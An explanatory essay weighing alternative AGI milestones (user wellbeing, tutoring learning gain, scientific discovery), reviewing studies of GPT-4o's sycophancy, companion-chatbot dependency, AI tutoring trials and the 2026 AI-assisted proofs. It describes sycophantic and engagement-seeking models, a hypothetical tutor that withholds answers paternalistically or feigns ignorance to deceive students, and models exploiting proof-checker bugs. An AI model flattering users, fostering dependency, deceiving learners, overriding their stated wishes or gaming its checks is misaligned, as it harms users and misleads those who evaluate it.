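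OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it used similar evidence, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and patterns of use. If users' approval was misleading during training, it was likely to be misleading in the test too.

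OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch even when quantitative results looked good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

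OpenAI's account of its own mistake is unusually direct evidence that the choice of measure can change an AI's character. The company's official milestone played no part in the mistake. OpenAI still defined AGI by economically valuable work, but it was training its most popular product partly on whether people liked talking to it.

### Trials that last for weeks

Whether long-term satisfaction is a better target depends on how people's opinions of a companion change. To study this in their trial, Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to show emotion, joke, confide and express interest in the user. About 2,000 people each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

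After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over time, and grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions, though most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

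These results suggest that OpenAI's promise would correct part of the error, because ratings favour relationship-seeking much less after a month than at first. Optimizing for return visits could make the error worse, since a person who wants the AI more and likes it less may still come back every day. The researchers also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. This is consistent with labs having trained on first impressions, but doesn't prove that they did.

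*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes an earlier trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. On average, people became very slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. At typical levels of use, voice users were a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users, but these advantages faded with heavier use. Discussing personal topics left people slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than discussing whatever they liked.

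The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or something else in people's lives could explain the average changes. Heavier users ended up lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more. Average use was just over five minutes a day, so the trial is weak evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion chatbot.

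In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block access. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect, and broader wellbeing did not change. The difference was still there two weeks later among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

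These people used AI mostly for work and other practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. An assistant meant only for tasks can therefore also affect its user's social life. A lab with a labour-centric milestone would have no reason to measure this effect, and might count it as a gain whenever a colleague no longer has to answer a question.

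The best evidence that AI can change the standard by which people judge it comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In the main study, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI over three weeks or had no AI. Those with a sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with real-life social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral model. They spent no less time with other people, so their opinion of their social lives seems to have changed more than their social lives did. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to.

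Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept up intense use reported lower wellbeing, and less time with others in person accounted for much of the link. The associations were small, and because nobody was assigned to use the service, other factors could explain them. For example, someone whose friends had moved away might both talk to chatbots more and feel worse. Almost two thirds of the original group were also missing from the second survey, and missing users could similarly mislead a lab that used wellbeing as its score.

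### What companies say they optimize

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI says that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". This standard suits a tax question better than companionship, because someone who came for company has no obvious point at which to leave. OpenAI says it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are sometimes such a sign, but Kirk and colleagues' trial gives a reason to doubt that people return only to what is good for them.

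Companion companies have been less cautious. Kirk and colleagues, in their paper on socioaffective alignment, recount that Replika's chief executive once described a companion that is always there and never criticises, and asked "how can you not fall in love with that?" They also cite a 2023 estimate that people spent about four times as long with Character.AI as with ChatGPT. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok app. One of them, Ani, had an affection score that rose as the user talked to it, and higher levels unlocked more intimate behaviour, which gave users another reason to keep talking.

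None of this shows what the companies reward in training. A company could sincerely reject time spent as a goal and still train on thumbs-up ratings that favour the same behaviour, as OpenAI had done a few months before its August statement. Advertising also gives a company a strong reason to want longer conversations, while a flat subscription gives it little, since each message adds to its computing costs.

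### Lawsuits and laws

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI deceptively presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. The states also cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency.

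OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update partly supports the states, because it acknowledges that training on users' approval probably made the model more flattering. But it describes a mistake that the company reversed within days. The states would need other evidence to show that OpenAI wanted people to become dependent.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children, including break reminders and safeguards against content about self-harm. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures make it unlikely that most teenagers use ChatGPT mainly as a companion. They are much weaker evidence about the teenagers in the lawsuits, because a low average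 can include a few heavy users. If 95 teenagers in 100 spend 8 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other five spend 140, the average is still 14.6 minutes.

Companion-chatbot laws in New York and California deal mainly with disclosure and emergencies. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules and also requires operators to remind users known to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. An earlier draft also restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that provision. A company can comply with both laws and still train its companion to maximise time spent. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing this by banning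 manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. Regulators may find that hard to prove when the influence builds up over hundreds of pleasant conversations.

### The case for a wellbeing goal

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-based assistant did. It helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and the relief came largely from feeling heard. In another study, texting daily with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI, though the two people had briefly met first.

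The young adults interviewed for *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) mostly thought that their romantic relationships with AI had helped them. One participant credited a companion's support with improving her mood and helping her take her medication. Another wasn't sure whether a companion had given the right answer or "just the answer I wanted to hear", but felt better either way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025), which is mostly about risks, accepts that a well-designed companion could help people handle human relationships better, and could particularly help people whose disabilities keep them from ordinary social life. But heavy, dependent use also seems most likely to worsen loneliness in people without strong human support, according to the research summarised in *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026).

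A companion can also be built to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomized trial of Flourish, an app for students whose AI coach moves from conversation to short exercises based on wellbeing research. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, apparently referring to the same trial, reports that students with the app had better emotional and general wellbeing than students without it.

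A wellbeing goal would arguably reward care more directly than a labour goal does. GDPval's graders never learn what happened to the client. A lab that scored its AI on users' lives six months later would have a reason to value an assistant that told somebody to sleep, ring a sister or abandon a ruinous business plan. It would also have a reason to value honesty, at least when bad advice has consequences within six months. A comforting lie that the user never discovers would still score well, so the lab would need to reward honesty separately.

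Wellbeing is hard to train for because it changes slowly and for many reasons. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in wellbeing of d standard deviations between two models, a simple randomized comparison needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. For a difference of 0.05, that is about 6,400 people per model. ChatGPT has more than enough users, but each comparison would take months, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A lab would be tempted to train a second model to predict later wellbeing from a single conversation and use its predictions as the reward. The companion could then learn to produce conversations that the second model scores highly but that don't improve people's wellbeing.

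Wellbeing is therefore more useful as a test before release than as a training score. A company could randomly assign volunteers to the old or new model for several months, ask them about sleep and time with friends as well as satisfaction, and follow up with those who stop using the model. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o already used random groups, but it measured whether people liked the model and ended too early to show how the model affected them.

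## Tutoring as the goal

A tutoring milestone would depend on what a person can do after the AI's help ends, whereas OpenAI's Charter and Google DeepMind's scales describe what an AI system can do. A model that writes a perfect essay for a student has completed the task, but the student may have learned nothing.

The natural measure is learning gain, which is how much better a student performs afterwards in a test without the AI. Students also learn from ordinary lessons, so researchers compare them with a control group that had no tutor. Suppose tutored pupils improve from 40 points to 58 on average, while similar pupils without the tutor improve from 40 to 52. The tutor added 6 points. To compare results from different tests, researchers divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores vary:

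effect size = (gain with the tutor − gain without it)/standard deviation

If the standard deviation is 15 points, the effect size is 6/15, or 0.4. If scores also follow a bell curve, the average tutored pupil would do better than about 66% of the untutored ones.

### Bloom's two sigma

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutoring had an effect of two standard deviations, or "two sigma". The average tutored student did better than 98% of students in conventional classes, as VanderVeen (2014) recounts in *Personalization and the 2 Sigma Problem*. Few schools can afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well.

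Two sigma has been a target for educational technology ever since. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* describes how Khan Academy founder Sal Khan and others hope that AI tutors will deliver what Bloom promised. But Bloom's tutored students also took regular tests and got extra teaching on whatever they had failed to learn, and nobody has replicated the result. A literature review by the blog Nintil found many small, non-randomized trials and concluded that tutoring most likely doesn't reach two sigma.

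Later research still found that tutoring works. A handbook chapter from AEFP, an American association for research on education policy, cites an average effect of about 0.29 standard deviations across 96 randomized trials, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 61st. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 282 trials. Effects in the trials that most resembled large American programmes to raise standardized test scores were only a third to a half as large as in the full set.

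A lab that adopted two sigma as its milestone would therefore be aiming for about seven times the average effect of human tutoring. The easiest way to reach it might be to choose a test that closely matched the lessons. "As good as a human tutor" is a more realistic target, but someone would have to specify whether that means a tutor in a small, careful programme or a citywide one. AI tutoring might lose less of its effect as it spreads, since copying a model is easier than hiring thousands of good tutors, but pupils would still have to use it.

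### Better practice, worse exams

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 or no AI during four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some used a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. Others used a guarded tutor, which had guidance from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All of them later took an exam without AI. Compared with students who never had AI, they scored as follows:

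| | Practice problems | Later exam |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Judged by completed tasks, both versions would have been large successes. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded tutor largely prevented the harm, but KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* points out that students who practised without AI did just as well on the exam as those who used it. The trial is therefore good evidence that a tutor's design matters, but it provides none that this tutor taught more than ordinary practice did.

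At Harvard, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues got a better result in autumn 2023. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how 194 students studied one topic in class and another at home with an AI tutor, half starting with the class and half with the tutor. They averaged 4.4 on the test after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes. The reported doubling refers to improvement since the test before the lesson, while the final scores were only 22% higher.

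The comparison was demanding because the classes already used active learning, in which students solve problems together before the lecturer explains. But the students took the tests right after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered a month later. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the researchers gave the tutor correct solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. They also scheduled and supervised the home sessions over Zoom, so it isn't clear how many students would have used the tutor unprompted.

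### A tutor with a supervisor

Google's LearnLM is a family of models fine-tuned for teaching. In 2025 Google tested it with Eedi, a British mathematics platform, on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or an online chat with a tutor. In some chats a human tutor worked alone, while in others LearnLM drafted each message and a human tutor approved, edited or replaced it. LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, reported these success rates:

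| | Same question, second try | First question on the next topic |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with supervisor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat written hints by about 26 percentage points when pupils retried the same question, but by only 4.5 points when pupils tried the next topic without help. A lab that measured tutoring by the retried question would greatly overestimate how much the tutor had taught.

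LearnLM's lead of 5.5 points over the human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4. Eedi cautioned that the trial is "not definitive proof". The trial also tested LearnLM and a qualified teacher working together. The teachers sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most a tiny change, such as a deleted emoji, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Of the messages they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace, usually because LearnLM was still asking questions after the pupil had lost patience, and some pupils might have given up without the teachers.

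### Classroom trials in 2026

Google later tested Gemini's Guided Learning, a feature that teaches through questions, in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes with 1,763 students either to use it in half their lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini. The effect size was 0.258, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.488, which is roughly enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

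That is close to the average for human tutoring, at what may be a much lower cost. But teachers planned the lessons, students worked in pairs on tablets or computers, and the class discussed the results, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini. Stronger students also gained more, and the researchers' estimates imply that a student one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

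The largest American trial was less encouraging. Oreopoulos and colleagues studied 6,997 pupils at 20 schools who practised mathematics on a computer, with or without an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. According to a summary by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford, the tutor slowed practice and did not improve overall scores on a later test. When pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, the tutor helped with one practised item but not with the broader measure.

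In a trial of a narrower change, Chung and colleagues gave 770 Taiwanese students the same GPT-4o tutor for a five-month programming course, but let software choose the order of exercises for only some of them. Those students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than the others on a certification exam taken without AI, so choosing the next exercise well made a difference beyond the tutor's conversation.

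### What the whole body of research supports

Stanford's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) draws on 1,686 papers, only 52 of which met the reviewers' standard for showing cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or guided their practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Walker and colleagues found no evidence yet on whether AI can produce long-term learning gains. The longest delays before testing were short by the standards of education. In two of the new American studies, gains lasted between three days and a week.

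The economist David Deming is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) counted 49 broadly positive studies out of 75, with 16 mixed or null and 10 negative. Because researchers sometimes leave disappointing results unpublished, Deming separately checked 14 studies whose authors had registered their plans in advance. Nine were positive, nearly the same proportion as in the full set. This is somewhat reassuring, but with 14 studies the true proportion could easily be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. A count of positive results also gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one.

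Summaries of this research can be worse than the studies themselves. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 papers that each combined many studies of AI in education. All 39 reached a positive conclusion, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. A company announcing a tutoring milestone could easily find a favourable number to cite. The Stanford review supports a more modest claim, that some AI tutors help some students over short periods.

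### Training for learning gain

Both of Google's trials used learning gain to judge a finished model. Training a model to increase it would be harder because learning gain, like wellbeing, takes too long to measure after every attempt. A lab could do it roughly like this:

1. Give a random half of a large group of students the new tutor, and the other half the old one.
2. Test everyone some weeks later, under supervision and without AI, on questions the lab hasn't seen.
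3. Train a second model to predict a student's test result from the tutoring conversations and the student's earlier scores.
4. Let the tutor practise on simulated students, which are language models playing learners, and reward it according to the predictions and to teachers' ratings.
5. Repeat the trial with the improved tutor, to check that real students learn more too.

The trials in steps 1 and 5 need a lot of students. For individually randomized people, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,600 in each group. But schools usually assign whole classes, and classmates tend to have similar scores because they share a teacher. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number by

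1 + (m − 1)·r

where m is the class size and r is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If m is 25 and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 3.4, and each group needs about 5,400 pupils. Adjusting for earlier test scores reduces the number, but a lab would still need thousands of pupils to choose between two versions of a tutor.

Each trial also takes so long that the tutor may be out of date by the end. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. The researchers accepted this because ordinary schools would also get the new model, but it makes the result harder to use as feedback on either model. Eedi's *Launched* describes a second, 12-week trial with DeepMind involving 1,525 pupils. A larger trial of Eedi, with about 5,900 pupils, is due to run through the 2026–27 school year, according to J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap*. These timetables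 suit education research, but a lab training a model would want results the same day.

The delayed test also has weaknesses. Students must take it without AI, which is difficult to ensure outside an exam room. Deming reports that in a Brown University course that had banned AI, students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm and 49% on a supervised final. The final may have been harder, but a lab that trained on take-home scores could reward its tutor for other chatbots' answers. A tutor can also teach to the test, just as a teacher paid by test scores might. Outside examiners and fresh questions help with this, but a mathematics test still wouldn't measure curiosity.

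Step 3 requires the lab to link children's conversations to their results. In Sierra Leone, Google removed personal details from the transcripts before analysing them. The team now wants to link particular tutoring moves to learning outcomes, which would require a code that matches each conversation to a student's score. A struggling child's conversations may cover much more than mathematics, and schools could reasonably refuse to let a company train on them.

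Simulated students are quick, cheap and raise no such privacy problem, but they are a poor substitute for children. A language model playing a confused 13-year-old can already do the mathematics, so it may only appear to learn from a lesson. It also won't act bored or try to end the lesson unless somebody designs it to. A tutor trained on such patient pupils would probably ask too many questions, which is the fault Eedi's teachers most often corrected in LearnLM.

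Those corrections could be used to train a model, because in 926 cases the trial produced both LearnLM's draft and the version a teacher preferred. But teachers judge whether a message looks like good teaching, and they can be wrong about what works. Cao and colleagues compared two ways of responding to 199 American college students. One gave the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while the other began with encouragement and hints. Students who got immediate answers scored higher afterwards, though many teachers would presumably prefer the hints.

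At least one small study has used reinforcement learning in a tutoring system. Rotter and colleagues trained a program to decide when 105 university students in Spain could use a chatbot during reading tasks. Students whose access was controlled this way scored higher afterwards than those who could use the chatbot freely. They did not do significantly better than students with no chatbot, so the program may have learned mainly to limit the harm from unrestricted chatbot use.

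### Why students may prefer the worse tutor

Student ratings would be far cheaper than delayed tests, and a lab could collect millions of them. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics*, a paper on Eedi's follow-up trial, notes that most published evaluations of AI tutors rely on user satisfaction or short laboratory tasks.

Kreijkes and colleagues showed that satisfaction can be a misleading measure of learning. They had 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 study texts by using a chatbot, taking notes, or doing both. Pupils who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least, but pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful. In another study, on learning biology, people who used a text-only AI scored lowest, though they found it easier and more engaging than searching a textbook.

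A student who rates a lesson knows how hard it felt and whether the problem got solved, but not how they will do on next month's exam. Working something out for yourself feels slow and often involves being wrong, while reading a clear solution feels like understanding it. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students in the Turkish trial who had used AI, even high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. Training on students' ratings would favour the plain chatbot for the same reason that training on users' approval favours flattery. The harm would be harder to notice than flattery, because a student can suspect a compliment but has little way to tell how much they would have learned from a harder lesson.

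Student ratings sometimes match how much students learn. Harvard's students were more engaged with the tutor that taught them more. In Cao's trial, students found the hints more encouraging but also more effortful, and they learned less from them. So a lab can't assume that an unpopular or difficult tutor is good, and has to measure learning separately.

### Helping and teaching

A model trained for learning gain would sometimes do better by refusing its user's request. If a student asks for the solution to an equation and a hint would teach more, training would favour the hint. On work tasks such as GDPval's, withholding the requested answer is a failure to follow instructions. One of Eedi's tutors described a child replying, "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" when LearnLM asked them to dig deeper into an answer that was already correct.

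The same question can also call for different responses. A nurse who asks how to convert a dose during a shift needs the number at once, while a nursing student who asks the evening before an exam may be better off working it out. A model trained only on learning gain would try to teach both. To avoid this, it would have to work out what each person wants, or ask.

Withholding answers for a user's own good can easily become paternalism. The tutor acts on its own estimate of what will benefit the user and treats the user's stated wish as an obstacle. Learning gain also doesn't account for the user's time, so a tutor could raise its score by making every conversation longer. It might even learn to pretend that it didn't know the answer, if students tried harder when they thought they were solving the problem together. This is a familiar trick among human teachers, but a lab that rewarded it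 would be training its model to deceive people. Saying "I can give you the answer, but try this step first" avoids the deception, though students might learn less.

Many adults may just want the answer. Barcaui found that Brazilian students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, compared with 5.8 for those who used traditional resources. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. For students, the time saved is probably not worth the lost learning. But an office worker who will never need the topic again might happily give up the knowledge to save 2.6 hours, and it is hard to see why an AI company should overrule that choice. The evidence for overruling it is also mixed, since immediate answers taught more in Cao's trial and the guarded tutor in Turkey did no better than ordinary practice.

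The most practical solution is to let people choose. ChatGPT's Study Mode and Gemini's Guided Learning are separate features, so a user who turns one on is asking for hints. A tutor that then withholds an answer is following the user's instructions. For children, teachers and parents can reasonably make some of these choices, as teachers did when they set the objectives in Sierra Leone.

Choice doesn't remove the conflict entirely. Deming compares learning with AI to Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A student might turn on study mode at eight and demand the answer at eleven. If the tutor answers immediately, the mode offers little protection against temptation, but if it refuses, it overrides what the student now wants. For an adult, a reasonable compromise is to remind the student of the earlier choice once and then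 give the answer.

Even adults have some reason to value learning above convenience. Bastani and colleagues argue that people need skills of their own because AI makes mistakes and its users have to check its work. A nurse who has never learned to convert doses can't notice when a chatbot gets one wrong. This argument weakens for everyday questions as models become more reliable, but people who supervise AI systems will still need to understand the work they are checking. Making learning gain a goal would give a lab a reason to preserve that understanding, which counting only completed tasks would not. The commercial incentive is weaker because students who learn successfully from a tutor have less need to come back.

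## Scientific discovery as the goal

Learning gain takes weeks to measure. A new theorem is right or wrong whatever anybody thinks of it, and a computer can sometimes check it within days. This makes discovery an attractive milestone for an AI lab. Several proposals are more specific than the invention level on OpenAI's 2024 scale, and they differ greatly in who could recognise success and how long that would take:

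| Milestone | Who or what recognises success | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovering relativity | Physicists who know the answer | Days after the system commits to a theory |
| Solving an open mathematical problem | A proof checker, then mathematicians | Days for correctness, often years for importance |
| Making a new material | A laboratory that makes it and measures its structure | Weeks to years |
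| Finding a new treatment | Clinical trials and regulators | Usually many years |

### Relativity, open problems and medicines

The relativity test comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed* contains an early version, in which he said that an AGI should be able to invent its own scientific conjectures as well as prove existing ones. He asked whether AI, which could play Go at world-champion level, could have invented Go, or reached relativity with the information Einstein had.

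By February 2026 Hassabis had turned the relativity question into a test, described in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. A lab would train a system only on knowledge available by 1911 and see whether it could independently derive something like general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said.

This test is easier to grade than to set up. Einstein showed in November 1915 that his theory explained a tiny discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, and an examiner could ask for the same calculation. But a lab couldn't use an existing model, because all of them were trained on text about relativity. It would have to train a new model on text that predates the theory. There is far less of that text than modern models are trained on, so a failure might only show that the model had too little training data.

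The 1911 cutoff would also leave much of Einstein's early work on gravity in the training data. In 1907 he published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, and in 1911 he used it to predict how much the sun bends starlight, though his figure was half the correct value. A system that passed would have finished a theory whose main physical idea was in its training data. It would also have to submit a single theory, because if it produced 10,000 theories of gravity and an examiner picked out the right one, the examiner would have contributed much of the discovery.

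A lab could train for this by choosing many cutoff dates and rewarding a model for anticipating what scientists found next. That would reward agreement with history, so a true idea that nobody has had yet would score zero. Inventing a game like Go is even harder to grade, because people would have to play the new game for years before they knew whether it was good.

Open problems avoid the difficulty with old text because nobody has the answers. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026. An AI system must prove or disprove them within a fixed budget.

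When a lab chooses its list of problems in advance, readers can also see which ones its model failed to solve. OpenAI announced before Astra's release that the model had solved ten major open problems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success. Judging the result requires knowing how many problems OpenAI tried, because solving ten out of twelve would be a very different achievement from solving ten out of a thousand.

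Medicines take much longer. In 2021 Insilico Medicine announced that AI had helped it find a biological target and design a drug for a lung disease. In 2025 it published results from a trial with 71 patients, which is too few to establish that a drug works. A lab that made new treatments its milestone would train several generations of models before it learned whether the first had succeeded.

### Why mathematics moved first

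Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Yates (2026) points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is a much stricter test than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

For reinforcement learning, the checker supplies a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else. A training loop could run like this:

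1. The lab collects theorem statements in Lean, many of them translated by a model from textbooks and competitions.
2. The model writes many attempted proofs of each statement.
3. The checker accepts or rejects every attempt.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the accepted ones.
5. The improved model tries harder statements, including some that it failed before.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned in roughly this way. Together with a second system, it reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

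The checker's reliability matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model makes 5,000 attempts at a hard theorem and each has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so about five are right. A perfect checker would accept only those five. A checker that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs would also accept about 50 wrong ones, so about 91% of the proofs it rewarded would be wrong. Training on its scores would mostly teach the model to write bad proofs that it wrongly accepts.

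OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much less about how they trained the models behind the results of 2026, so the claim that proof checkers explain those results is only an inference. A lab can also train on problems with a definite final answer, which a simple program can compare with the correct one. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, uses problems of this kind. When Epoch launched Tier 4, its hardest set of problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Astra's score of 97.6% in September 2026 was on a revised version, and Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. A model that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning still gets full marks on such a test.

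Ease of checking is only part of the explanation. Labs can check code by running it, yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index while trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the software one. Software tests miss many errors that a proof checker would catch, which may be part of the reason. The two companies may also have focused on different things.

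### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and noted that human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. By autumn, people were struggling even to read the proofs.

On 6 October OpenAI released several hundred results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems where finding the best solution is impractical, so people settle for an approximation. One example is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The standard fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family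 of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

OpenAI supplied a Lean version of the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. He quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards proving the conjecture. She found the paper "so horribly written" that nobody could read it without AI help, but said it introduces a completely new mathematical code, built by "some crazy recursive construction". Subhash Khot posed the problem in 2002, and the paper draws on earlier human work. An advisory group of distinguished mathematicians recommended the release.

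On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

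The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code. Volunteers confirmed that it proved the intended statement, which experts had vetted earlier, and ran the proof through several independent checkers. They used an inert copy for these checks so that any malicious code in the original couldn't interfere. This precaution matters for training too, because a model rewarded by a checker may learn to exploit the checker's bugs.

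*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge says he had the plan of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" setting, and guided the work to the right analogous case. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October results, so a rival's AI contributed as well.

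*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that current AI could not have produced the proof alone and that the proof is no sign of AGI. Marcus is right about how much guidance Alpöge gave. But nobody has shown that Claude would have failed with less guidance, and OpenAI's models had produced major proofs in October with apparently much less human direction.

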